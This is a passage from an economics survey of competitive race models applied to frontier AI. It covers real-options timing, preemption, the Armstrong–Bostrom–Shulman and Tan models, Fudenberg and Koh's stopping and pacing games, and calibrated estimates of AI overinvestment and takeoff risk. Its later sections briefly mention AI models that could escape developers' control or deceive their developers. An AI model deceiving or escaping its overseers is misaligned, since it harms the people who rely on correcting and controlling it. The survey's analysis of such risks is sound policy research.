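In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that laggards are more persistent when progress depends partly on luck, but still ease off, as in the multi-stage race that Vickers studied. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), Grossman and Shapiro added that both firms step up their efforts if the follower catches up.

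Frontier AI looks closer to the race models in which a laggard can overtake the leader. Labs keep their unreleased models and most of their methods private, so rivals learn about progress late, and a new training method can put a laggard ahead. Secrecy and the chance of overtaking both give a lab that is somewhat behind a reason to keep spending. A large lead that everyone could see would probably make the race less intense than a small or secret one would.

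### When uncertainty makes waiting pay

The models above mostly treat the value of the prize as known. When it is uncertain, firms have another reason to wait, which economists study as real options. A firm that can invest but doesn't have to is like the holder of a financial option. If the market collapses, a firm that waited loses nothing, while one that has already built and can't recover its money bears the whole loss.

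The value of waiting can be large. Suppose the value of a project has no trend but fluctuates with a yearly volatility of σ, and the firm discounts at a yearly rate *r*. A firm without rivals should invest only when the project is worth β/(β − 1) times its cost, where

β = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/σ²)

With *r* at 10% and σ at about 32%, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. If it followed the usual rule and invested as soon as the project was worth more than it cost, it would build far too early.

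Waiting is risky when a rival might invest first. If the first to invest immediately takes everything, two equal firms go back to the usual rule of investing once the expected return covers the cost, and the option to wait loses its value. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studied a less extreme case, in which a firm pays a fixed cost to start research and then succeeds at some random later date.

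One firm may start early to get ahead while the other follows later, or both may hold back and then start together, later than a single firm would have. Each holds back because once it starts, its rival might lose the prize by waiting and so will start sooner. Weeds compares this delay to a long-distance race in which the runners stay in a pack until somebody breaks away near the end.

Calculations with Weeds's formulas suggest that joint delay needs rather special conditions. If the discount rate stays at 10% and each firm would take ten years on average to succeed once it starts, a volatility of 32% leads one firm to start early, ahead of its rival. At a volatility of 63%, both can wait until the prize is worth about 11 times the cost of starting, compared with about 7.5 times for a firm with no rival. But if success takes only one year on average, the firms race to start early even at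 63%. AI labs that expect a breakthrough within a year or two therefore have little reason to trust each other to wait, however uncertain its value.

Data centres differ from a single research project because firms keep adding to them. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* analyses two firms that build capacity repeatedly in a growing market. If demand is volatile enough, they invest together at the best date for society. Even when their timing is worse than that, the firms keep their profits under a wide range of plausible conditions, despite the rush to build.

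### Chips, power and sites

AI companies' advance contracts for chips, electricity and land closely resemble the early commitment in these models, though the three purchases commit a company to different degrees.

A site with a large grid connection is the closest match. It lasts for decades, and a rival can't use the same connection. But the site also works as an option, because the company that secures it doesn't have to fill it with chips straight away. The company gets ahead of its rivals for a small part of the total cost and can decide later whether to spend the rest.

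Chips fit preemption models less well. An early order can secure a place in the queue when supply is short, but chips soon lose value, though companies disagree about how soon. For 2025, Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five because technology was advancing faster, while Meta lengthened the expected life of some of its own to five and a half.

A race destroys more value when building costs fall faster. If the cost in Barzel's example fell by 30% a year instead of 10%, a single firm would wait about 6.9 years to build and gain 37.5. Rivals would build after 2.3 years and gain nothing, so the race would destroy three times as much value as it does at 10%.

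If a company can use spare capacity elsewhere, as Pichai has argued, it loses less by misjudging demand. But its commitment also deters rivals less, because it could easily back down.

All these models depend on what the second firm gets. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) adds the risk of a disaster that would hit every competitor. It assumes that whoever comes second in the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any human mental work) gets almost nothing. That assumption is a guess about a future technology, and so far coming second in AI has hurt firms much less.

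In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download and which performed similarly in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of R1's base model cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models were about three months behind the frontier on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

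Leads this short don't justify much haste by themselves. At a discount rate of 10%, a steady profit stream that would be worth 100 if it lasted forever is worth less than 6 if it lasts seven months, and about 2.5 if it lasts three. Cheap copying also favours waiting in the Fudenberg–Tirole game.

Loyal customers, or models that help build their successors, could still make a short lead valuable. Public tests also miss the models that labs don't release. And if progress speeds up, a lead of a few months will mean a bigger difference in what the models can do.

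Customers already waiting for capacity also give AI companies a simpler reason to build early, so a data centre that fills up as soon as it opens may not be premature. In Barzel's example, by contrast, the owner's only reason to build before the cost falls is fear of a rival.

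## Race models in which speed raises a shared danger

In the models so far, the worst that can happen to a firm is a loss of profit. Some economists and AI researchers have added a disaster that becomes more likely the faster firms go and that harms all of them, whoever causes it. Their results differ on whether this danger slows the race by itself, mostly because their assumptions differ about how a rival responds when a firm holds back.

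### Teams that give up safety for a better chance

Much of this literature goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report published in a journal in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

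A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A firm that cares only about the prize has an *e* of 1, because it gets nothing if a rival succeeds. People who would also enjoy the benefits of a rival's AI have a lower *e*.

Suppose all the teams know each other's abilities, *e* is 1, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by going just below 0.2, and it would do so because it prefers a 20% chance of success to none. The leader therefore lowers its own safety to 0.3, where the runner-up can no longer win by choosing a lower level. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so close races are more dangerous.

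The report's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *e* is 1 and μ is 2:

| Number of teams | No team knows any ability, even its own | Each team knows only its own ability | All abilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom beats four others.

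Lower enmity always helps. Halving *e* in the table's bottom left case cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

Surprisingly, information is harmful in this model. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its safety. Teams without information can't react in these ways. But the teams choose their safety only once and can't respond to each other, so they can use information to decide when to gamble but not to coordinate on holding back.

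### Firms that divide a budget between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide resources between speed and safety rather than choosing a safety level. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays arrival. The model shows that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and disaster becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

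A simple example, much cruder than their model, can produce both results. Suppose identical firms each divide a budget between speed and safety. As in Tullock's contest, a firm's chance of winning is its share of all firms' spending on speed. If it wins, the chance of disaster equals the fraction of its own budget that it spent on speed. A safe winner earns 100, but in a disaster every firm loses 100, including any that dropped out. With *n* firms, each puts (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1) of its budget into speed in equilibrium.

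| Number of firms | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff of each firm | Payoff of a firm that drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −20 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 | −27 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 | −31 |

When a firm moves money from safety to speed, it becomes more likely to win the race, but a win also becomes more dangerous. A firm with many rivals expects only a small chance of winning, so it gives less weight to the danger its own win would create.

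The critical number in this example is three. With five firms, each expects to lose 14 and would be better off if nobody raced. A firm that drops out expects to lose even more, because the others keep racing and it still suffers any disaster they cause. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda likewise explains that firms that would suffer from a disaster anyway "may as well participate" and hope to win.

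In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make them safer, because they can invest in both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This would also protect a few companies from new competitors, and customers would probably pay higher prices.

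Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see some merit in a cautious public AI project, although it would add a competitor. To help, it would have to slow the private firms by more than its entry speeds them up. The researchers found that a firm can gain from credibly promising to go slowly, because its rivals then slow down too. Such a promise is worth making only if restraint changes what rivals do, and some of the other models assume it doesn't.

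### Tan's case that shared danger cancels out

Tan argues that no disaster is too large to be worth risking if the rival would suffer it too. Two players can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the game. Let *V* be what a safe AGI is worth, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster to each player and *S* the loser's share of the prize. The expected payoffs are

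Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The term with *D* appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose *V* is 100, *I* is 40, π is 80%, *D* is 400 and the loser gets nothing. The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 80 − 40 = −40, and the follower's is −80. Each player would rather lose 40 than 80, so both try to deploy first. If *D* were 800, the payoffs would be −120 and −160, and both would still try to deploy first. Deploying is better than following when *V* exceeds 50, but its expected payoff is positive only when *V* exceeds 150, or 250 if *D* is 800. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the danger grows.

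The result depends on the follower's payoff of −80. Tan contrasts the race with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first normally survives, so waiting is worth about zero and a worse war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, a firm's restraint protects no one, because its rival deploys instead, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster.

If a firm expects its rival to wait, waiting is again worth zero and deploying is worth −40, so the firm waits. There are then two stable outcomes, in which either both firms rush or neither does. The second exists only if the danger is large enough. With *D* at only 150, deploying would earn 10 even against a rival that waits. Tan cites a similar finding from a 2025 model by RAND, an American research organisation, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage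 of being first. Tan replies that RAND modelled players who had not yet started racing, whereas in the real race each side already assumes the other is accelerating.

A better defence comes from the preemption models. Safety research gradually raises π, and deployment breaks even in this example when π reaches 88%. If both firms know that one of them will deploy at that point, each tries to deploy slightly before the other, as in Barzel's model, until the deployment point falls to 40%, where leading and following are equally bad. An otherwise stable agreement to wait until deployment is worthwhile can therefore break down if each firm is sure that the other will eventually deploy and can do so without warning.

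But the unravelling relies on tiny steps. Suppose that when one firm holds back, its rival takes long enough to deploy that π rises from 80% to 90%. The loss from following is now 40, the same as from leading. If *D* is 800, the loss is 80 from following and 120 from leading, so the firm waits, and the size of the danger affects its choice. Tan's cancellation holds for a rival that is ready to deploy immediately, but it is much less convincing for a lab that needs months of further work first.

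When firms disagree about whose AGI is safer, danger can speed up the race. If a firm thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, it expects to lose 120 instead of 80 by following, and this extra reason to lead grows with *D*. Tan calls it the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Two rivals can each believe their own AGI is safer, but at most one of them can be right. For the same reason, Tan doubts that fear after a small AI disaster would slow the race, unless the disaster led governments to change the payoffs.

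### Liability and a shared prize

Tan's remedies are meant to break the symmetry between leader and follower. If only the firm that deploys is liable for a disaster, the danger no longer cancels out. Because a disaster costs each player *D*, Tan calculates that a liability of 2*D* would lead a firm to deploy only when the players' joint payoff is positive. In the example, a liability of 800 raises the value at which a firm deploys from 50 to 250.

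No firm could pay for a global catastrophe, and the worst kind would leave no one to compensate. Tan therefore proposes that a firm post collateral in advance and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. In the formula, by contrast, a firm pays only if its AI turns out to be unsafe. A certified firm would not risk its collateral, so its caution would depend on how good the certifiers are. The figure 2*D* counts only the harm to the two players, and the right figure would be far higher if a disaster also hurt everyone else.

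A larger share for the loser also gives firms less reason to rush. In the example, firms would wait for the socially best moment if the loser received 40% of the prize, and the required share approaches one half as *D* grows. Tan would provide this share through a windfall clause, a binding promise to share exceptional profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies the same remedy using the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which paying the losers amounts to lowering enmity.

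The main weakness of prize sharing is enforcement. Tan assumes that the winner of the AGI race will dominate the loser completely, and a winner that powerful could refuse to pay. If courts could still force it to pay, its dominance would be incomplete and the race less desperate than Tan supposes. Prize sharing therefore looks more practical for ordinary commercial rivals than for the all-or-nothing race for which Tan recommends it.

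### When fear of disaster makes firms stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion, though their firms are just as selfish. Two firms improve their technology at the same steady pace until each stops for good. Progress raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's. While the more advanced firm keeps going, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

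A firm can decide whether to continue by assuming that its rival's technology stays fixed. It should continue as long as the growth rate of profit from its own progress exceeds the hazard rate, and stop otherwise. For example, a firm that earns 100 a year is worth 1,000 at a discount rate of 10%. If its own progress raises profit by 4% a year, continuing adds 40 a year to its value. A hazard of 2% a year creates an expected loss of 20 a year, so the firm continues. At a hazard of 5%, the expected loss rises to 50 a year, so it stops.

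The waste arises because the rival's technology also advances. Suppose the rival's progress reduces the firm's profit by 3% a year. When both advance, each firm's profit grows by only 1% a year, so their joint profit would be highest if they stopped as soon as the hazard reached 1%. Instead, they continue until it reaches 4%. Between 1% and 4%, each firm takes a risk to gain business that comes mostly from the other, and only a common rule would help.

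Above 4%, each firm wants to stop if its rival does, so each needs assurance that the other will stop. They have that assurance if they can observe each other perfectly. The first firm to stop knows that its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too, so the firms never develop the technology past that point in equilibrium.

It is hard to tell from what lab leaders say which of these situations the real labs are in. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would also pause. He answered "I think so". Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the example, firms facing a 2% hazard would also welcome a pause that bound everyone, but each would break it if it could. Amodei's worry about enforcement fits that case better than the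 one in which each firm would pause if assured that the others would.

### Slow news and untrustworthy rivals

A lab can't instantly see that a competitor has stopped. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped loses business to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues. Suppose the hazard stays at 5% and the other numbers are as before. The formulas in *Racing to Ruin* then give these values for a firm that earns 100 a year now:

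| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 1,000 |
| The firm stops, and its rival notices after a year on average | 932 |
| Both firms race until disaster strikes | 714 |
| The firm stops, but its rival never does | 556 |

If news took more than ten years to arrive on average, stopping first would be worth less than 714. Both firms could then race forever, each because the other does, and this would certainly end in disaster. If news arrives faster, both eventually stop, though each would prefer to stop second. They may race too long as each waits for the other, but the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in news.

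Distrust is more damaging than delay in this example. Suppose a firm fears that its rival may be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. If news takes a year to arrive, the firm that stops first gets 932 if the rival is rational and 556 if it is crazy, compared with 714 for racing. Stopping is the better choice only if the chance that the rival is rational is at least 42%. Below that, both firms race to disaster even if both are rational.

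Faster monitoring means a firm loses less by stopping first, but it can also tempt firms to break an agreement to stop on the same day. Each firm can keep going until it confirms that its rival has stopped. If confirmation takes years, waiting adds years of danger, so the firm does better to keep its word. But waiting adds little danger when confirmation takes only months, so both firms wait for the other and neither stops.

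Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an extremely dangerous technology, whose hazard rate is 100% a year. Each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes three years to arrive on average, both firms can stop at once. If it takes one year, they always race to disaster. If it takes six months, a firm can gain by stopping first, so restraint becomes possible again. Where trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, though a large one would help.

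### Why danger deters in one model and not in the other

The crazy rival also explains most of the disagreement with Tan. Against a rival that never stops, a firm in *Racing to Ruin* earns 714 by racing and 556 by stopping, and racing remains better however high the hazard. Tan's players in effect face such a rival, because each treats the other's deployment as inevitable. Danger deters Fudenberg and Koh's rational firms because one firm's stopping can lead the other to stop, and together they can end the danger.

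The two models also differ in what a firm has to lose. Fudenberg and Koh's firms already earn profits and would keep them if they both stopped. Tan's loser gets almost nothing, so a firm has little to protect by being cautious. Alphabet, with its large older businesses, looks more like a firm in *Racing to Ruin*, while a lab that would go bankrupt if it fell behind looks more like one of Tan's players.

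Fudenberg and Koh show that their result weakens if the danger doesn't go away when firms stop. For example, an AI model already in use might remain dangerous for as long as it runs. By stopping, a firm would then avoid only further increases in the hazard. With perfect monitoring, it stops when the growth of its profit falls to the yearly rise in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard.

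With the same growth of 4% and discount rate of 10%, suppose further progress raises the hazard by half a percentage point a year. At a hazard of 2%, growth is below the threshold of 0.5/12, or about 4.2%, so the firm stops. At a hazard of 5%, growth is above the threshold of 0.5/15, or about 3.3%, so the firm continues. The firm is less careful when the hazard is already high because its future profits are worth less. Whether danger deters therefore depends partly on whether the risk from AI comes mainly from building stronger models or from having them around, which is a technical question that economists can't settle.

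### Slowing down without stopping

Labs can slow down and speed up again, but *Racing to Ruin* rules this out. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can choose any speed between zero and a maximum and change it at any time. Safety, meaning all that society knows about controlling the technology, advances by itself at a fixed pace. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety can handle. Above that level, both firms face a hazard that persists during a pause until safety catches up.

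The firms can race, or they can pace by advancing exactly as fast as safety does. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed and the hazard above the safe level is constant. As before, a firm's own progress at full speed adds 4% a year to its profit, and its rival's progress at full speed subtracts 3%.

- **Below a hazard of 0.5% a year**, lasting cooperation is impossible. Racing together raises each firm's profit by 1% a year and pacing by only 0.5%, so the danger is too small to justify the slower growth.
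- **Between 0.5% and 2%**, either racing or pacing can last. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither gains by slowing down against a rival that always races.
- **Above 2%**, racing regardless of what the rival does is no longer an equilibrium. The danger outweighs even the extra 2% a year that a firm gains from its own progress by going at full speed, so it would slow down for a while even if its rival did not.

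Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. If safety advanced at 80% of the maximum speed, the two boundaries would fall to 0.2% and 0.8%.

In the middle range, the threat of a future race can keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and if either speeds up, both race forever. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. For hazards up to 2%, the firms can therefore pace forever whenever both prefer that to racing forever.

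It has to start early, though. If the technology is already far ahead of safety, the firms have to pause while safety catches up, still exposed to danger and without any growth. With a hazard of 1%, two evenly matched firms will pause if catching up takes less than about four years, and keep racing if it takes longer.

Secrecy about unreleased models can also undermine pacing. Suppose each firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys a model, after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that its rival never closes. In the example, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about four years if the hazard is 1%, but only up to about nine months if it is 0.6%. If the hazard is above 2%, they can sustain pacing with any delay.

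Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs could gain from committing to reveal their internal progress. Labs could do this by letting in an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models. Armstrong and colleagues seem to imply the opposite, but the effect of information depends on what firms can do with it. Learning that a rival is just behind is harmful if a lab can respond only by cutting safety. But a lab that learns its rival has kept a promise to slow down can keep its own without falling behind.

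### When firms supply safety unasked

In all of these models, safety work slows a firm down and earns nothing from customers. A firm still puts some effort into safety to protect its own future profits, but usually too little, because it ignores the part of the danger that falls on others (the hazard externality). Gan includes this externality in a model of several labs, each of which counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds.

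The shortfall is worst when rivals are close, when a little extra speed wins a lot of business, and when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. It can also disappear, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams that don't know anyone's ability choose full safety if μ is at least *e* times the number of teams, because reducing safety then adds too little to a team's chances of winning to be worth the risk.

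*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can't show whether firms would fund enough safety research, because safety in its model improves at no cost to anyone. In practice, rivals can benefit from a lab's new safety method as they can from any other discovery, so each lab may prefer to let another do the work. But if a rival adopts the method and also bears the cost of using it, the lab that published it falls behind by less than if it used the method alone.

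Customers can give a firm a reason to adopt a safety measure it would otherwise skip. Suppose a measure slows a firm down at a cost of 10 and reduces the expected harm from a disaster by 30, of which the firm would have borne 3. The firm won't adopt it, although society would gain a net 20. If the measure also makes the product reliable enough for customers to pay 8 more, the firm gains 11 for a cost of 10 and adopts it without any rule. Competition may then help, because a firm with a less reliable product loses customers to the others.

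Customer demand works best against faults that buyers notice and suffer from themselves. A company that uses an AI agent will pay for one that follows instructions and doesn't delete the company's files, and some of the work that makes an agent obedient probably also makes it less likely to escape control. But the same company has little reason to pay extra for a lab to spend six months checking whether an unreleased model would deceive its developers. Nearly all of the benefit would go to other people, and the buyer could get a newer model sooner from a lab that skipped the check.

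## Calibrated models that put numbers on the AI race

To estimate how much firms overspend, an economist has to put a number on everything in the model, including the size of the prize and how strongly spending affects who wins it. Economists call this calibration. Some of the numbers come from data, some are assumptions, and the economist sets the rest so that the model reproduces a known fact or a chosen scenario. The estimate is only as reliable as these inputs. Reproducing that fact or scenario is not evidence that the model is right, because the economist fitted the model to it.

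Two calibrated models from 2026 cover the AI race, one dealing with how much money firms invest and the other with how fast labs develop dangerous technology.

### How far investment exceeds the efficient level

*The AI investment race*, by the economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, treats the AI boom as a contest for a few dominant positions that bring in most of the revenue. It uses data from company accounts and disclosed deals. In what the paper describes as a conservative baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. They invest about three times the efficient amount when demand is less elastic, meaning that price cuts bring in fewer extra sales.

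A third of spending is excess when firms invest 1.5 times the efficient amount, and two thirds is excess when they invest three times the efficient amount. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* projects that the five largest cloud companies will spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined. If these ratios applied to that spending, the excess would be more than $330 billion at the lower ratio and $670 billion at the higher one.

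Competing firms overbuild more when demand is less elastic, as a small example shows. Suppose three firms build computing capacity at a cost of 1 per unit, and the price of a unit is 10 divided by the square root of their total capacity. Their joint profit would peak at 25 if they built 25 units in total. But each firm ignores the fall in price that its own units impose on the other two, so together they build about 69 units, 2.8 times the amount that maximises their joint profit, and earn only 14. With less elastic demand, extra capacity lowers the price faster and adds less to the firms' total revenue, though it still wins business from rivals. If the elasticity were 1.5 instead of 2, they would build 3.6 times the joint-profit amount.

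But customers in this example gain from the low price. They pay 1.20 for a unit that costs 1 to build, so society would be best off with 100 units rather than 69, even though 69 is already far more than is best for the firms.

Rungcharoenkitkul's paper compares investment in AI with its social returns. Firms overinvest by that standard only if a good part of their spending does little except decide who leads, as when three labs each pay to train nearly the same model. The estimate of overinvestment would be lower if users or other industries gained more from AI than the calibration allows for, if demand were more elastic, or if the second- and third-place firms kept a larger share of the revenue.

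The annual report, published about two weeks before the working paper, contains a related exercise based on Rungcharoenkitkul's work, so the two are not independent estimates. It covers total AI investment of between $2 trillion and $4.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. In one scenario, AI brings in all the revenue that firms expect. In the second, AI's productivity is half as high and part of the financing collapses. The sector's surplus shrinks as competition pushes up spending, and it can turn negative in the second scenario.

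BIS economists define that surplus as revenue minus capital expenditure and debt service. This is much closer to the firms' joint profit than to social welfare, because it leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay and subtracts interest that lenders receive. If the surplus were negative, the industry would have lost money, but AI could still have been worth building.

The economists also used evidence from past technology booms to calibrate the model. The report compares AI with four earlier booms, in canals, railways, electrification and the early internet, all of which ended in recessions. If the calibration relies mostly on cases like these, it will tend to make a bust look likely.

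### How debt and circular financing deepen a bust

Rungcharoenkitkul's second result is that how firms pay for the race makes it more fragile. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin from January, forecast that AI companies would move from spending their own cash to borrowing, and said that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". By October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) was describing a rising share of long-term debt and of complex arrangements that keep obligations off a company's balance sheet.

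Debt makes weak demand more damaging because it can force a company to sell at a bad time. Suppose a firm buys chips for 100 and demand turns out weak. The chips are now worth 70 in use but only 40 in a hurried sale, because the other AI companies that might buy them are short of money too. A firm without debt keeps the chips and loses 30. A firm that borrowed 80 has to sell, because it can't renew a loan larger than the value of the chips. The total loss is 60, of which the lenders bear 40. The sale also lowers the price that the next firm in trouble can get. In *The AI investment race*, such losses grow with debt, and larger booms end in deeper busts.

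Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) point out in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* that after the telecom bust of 2001, new companies could buy long-lived equipment at fire-sale prices. AI chips have short useful lives, so a newcomer that bought them cheaply after a crash could not use them for long.

Committing early raises both the chance of a bust and its cost. A company that signs a five-year contract for computing power has to keep paying even if customers don't come. The BIS annual report adds that shortages of electricity and chips encourage such contracts, because firms want to secure their supply. Some data centre leases have exit clauses, but these only move the loss from the tenant to the owner.

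Another source of fragility is circular financing, in which suppliers take stakes in their own customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab uses the money to buy $10 billion worth of chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and a $6 billion profit. Yet it has $4 billion less cash than before, and in return it holds only shares in the lab. If the lab fails, the chip maker loses both the value of those shares and a large customer.

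*Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) measures how common this is, using data on 1,246 AI firms. More than half of the money invested in AI firms between 2021 and 2025 came in deals with other AI firms. Of the deals between AI firms, 16% by number and 46% by value were circular, so the practice is concentrated in the largest deals. But the definition is broad. A deal counts as circular if the investor and the firm it invested in did any business with each other during those five years, and its full value counts even if only one of several investors qualifies.

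Circular deals can also make sense. Frost and colleagues explain that a supplier can see how heavily a customer uses its product and how fast the customer is growing, so it may judge better than a bank whether the customer is worth financing. A cloud company that owns part of a lab also has less reason to take business from it, which could make the race a little milder. But these deals risk making many firms depend on the same few customers. Rungcharoenkitkul's network analysis shows that trouble at one firm could spread to others through these links, especially if the network is concentrated.

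*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) separates signed contracts from announcements and letters of intent, and warns that popular deal totals of more than $800 billion mix all three. Letters of intent are easier to drop than signed contracts, so a model that treated them as firm commitments would overstate how much buyers have to pay in a downturn. Suppliers counting on those sales would still lose the revenue if buyers withdrew.

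### Three labs in Gan's takeoff period

Gan studies speed and leaves out finance. The model follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three labs stood to gain.

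When research slows, the labs know more about safety by the time they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer at that level with a model that could still escape their control. In Gan's calibration, they learn enough about safety to outweigh the added exposure. Their chance of getting through the period without a catastrophe is 25% when they race at full speed, and would rise to about 27% if all three took a month longer. Gan calls this benefit the value of a month and measures it as the fall in the total hazard over the whole period, which here is 8.3% for one month.

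A racing lab compares that benefit with what the month would cost it. By arriving a month earlier, it gains 0.25% from getting its payoff sooner and about 2.5% from a better chance at the prize, or 2.75% in all. Its extra speed also adds to the danger, but its research accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard. The lab therefore goes on speeding up until each month it saves adds three times 2.75% to the hazard of its own research, which is 8.25%, or 8.3% after rounding. This is the racing hurdle, the reduction in hazard that a month of delay must bring before a lab will accept it. In general, the hurdle is

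*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The last term, κ, measures how much an early arrival helps a lab win. Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, a π of one half and a κ of 0.075, so that a head start of a year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The hurdle then has three parts:

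- **Discounting** adds 0.25%, and would do so even if there were only one lab.
- **The hazard externality** adds 0.5%, because each lab counts only a third of the danger from its own research.
- **The contest** adds 7.5%, because a lab that arrives earlier takes some of its rivals' chances of winning.

A common rule that sets the same research share for every lab doesn't change any lab's chance of winning, and the labs together bear all of the hazard. Discounting is then their only reason to avoid delay, so as a group they would accept a month of delay for a hazard reduction of just 0.25%. When labs race, the reduction needed to justify the same delay is 33 times as large.

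| Case | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule cuts research by a factor of more than 800, yet takeoff lasts less than four times as long. One reason is that Gan assumes diminishing returns, so four times as much computing power only doubles the pace of research. The other is that computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the labs do, so after 69 months the labs have almost 3,000 times as much as at the start. It is hard to believe that companies would keep adding computing power at that rate for almost six years while doing hardly any research.

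Gan's rule would therefore not reduce capital expenditure. It would move computing power from research to customers, so a lab that obeyed it could still be overinvesting by the BIS paper's standard.

### More labs, one cautious lab, and open research

In the model, the race gets faster as more labs join. With two labs, the hurdle is 5% and each lab uses 11% of its computing power for research. With four, the hurdle is 10.6% and each lab uses all its computing power for research and safety, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 81% with four. This fits the finding of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that competition among more firms is more dangerous.

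But part of the effect comes from assuming that an extra lab makes each of the others less dangerous, which keeps the industry's total hazard the same at any given research share. If each lab instead carries a fixed amount of danger, the contest's part of the hurdle is largest with three labs and then declines. Labs may then slow down as more join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because there are more labs that could cause a catastrophe.

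A single cautious lab reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three.

The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize relative to what a lab keeps if it loses. If one lab makes a small cut, rivals slow down a little when the prize is relatively large and speed up when it is small. Gan's baseline happens to lie exactly on the boundary, where a small cut has no effect on rivals. The helpful response to a large cut is therefore unreliable.

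In this model, full publication slows the labs to the same pace as a common rule. If every lab immediately publishes its findings about capability, no lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps anyone win the prize. Each lab's research also moves all the labs forward, and they share the gain from arriving sooner and the added danger in the same proportion. Each lab therefore chooses as if it bore all of the danger.

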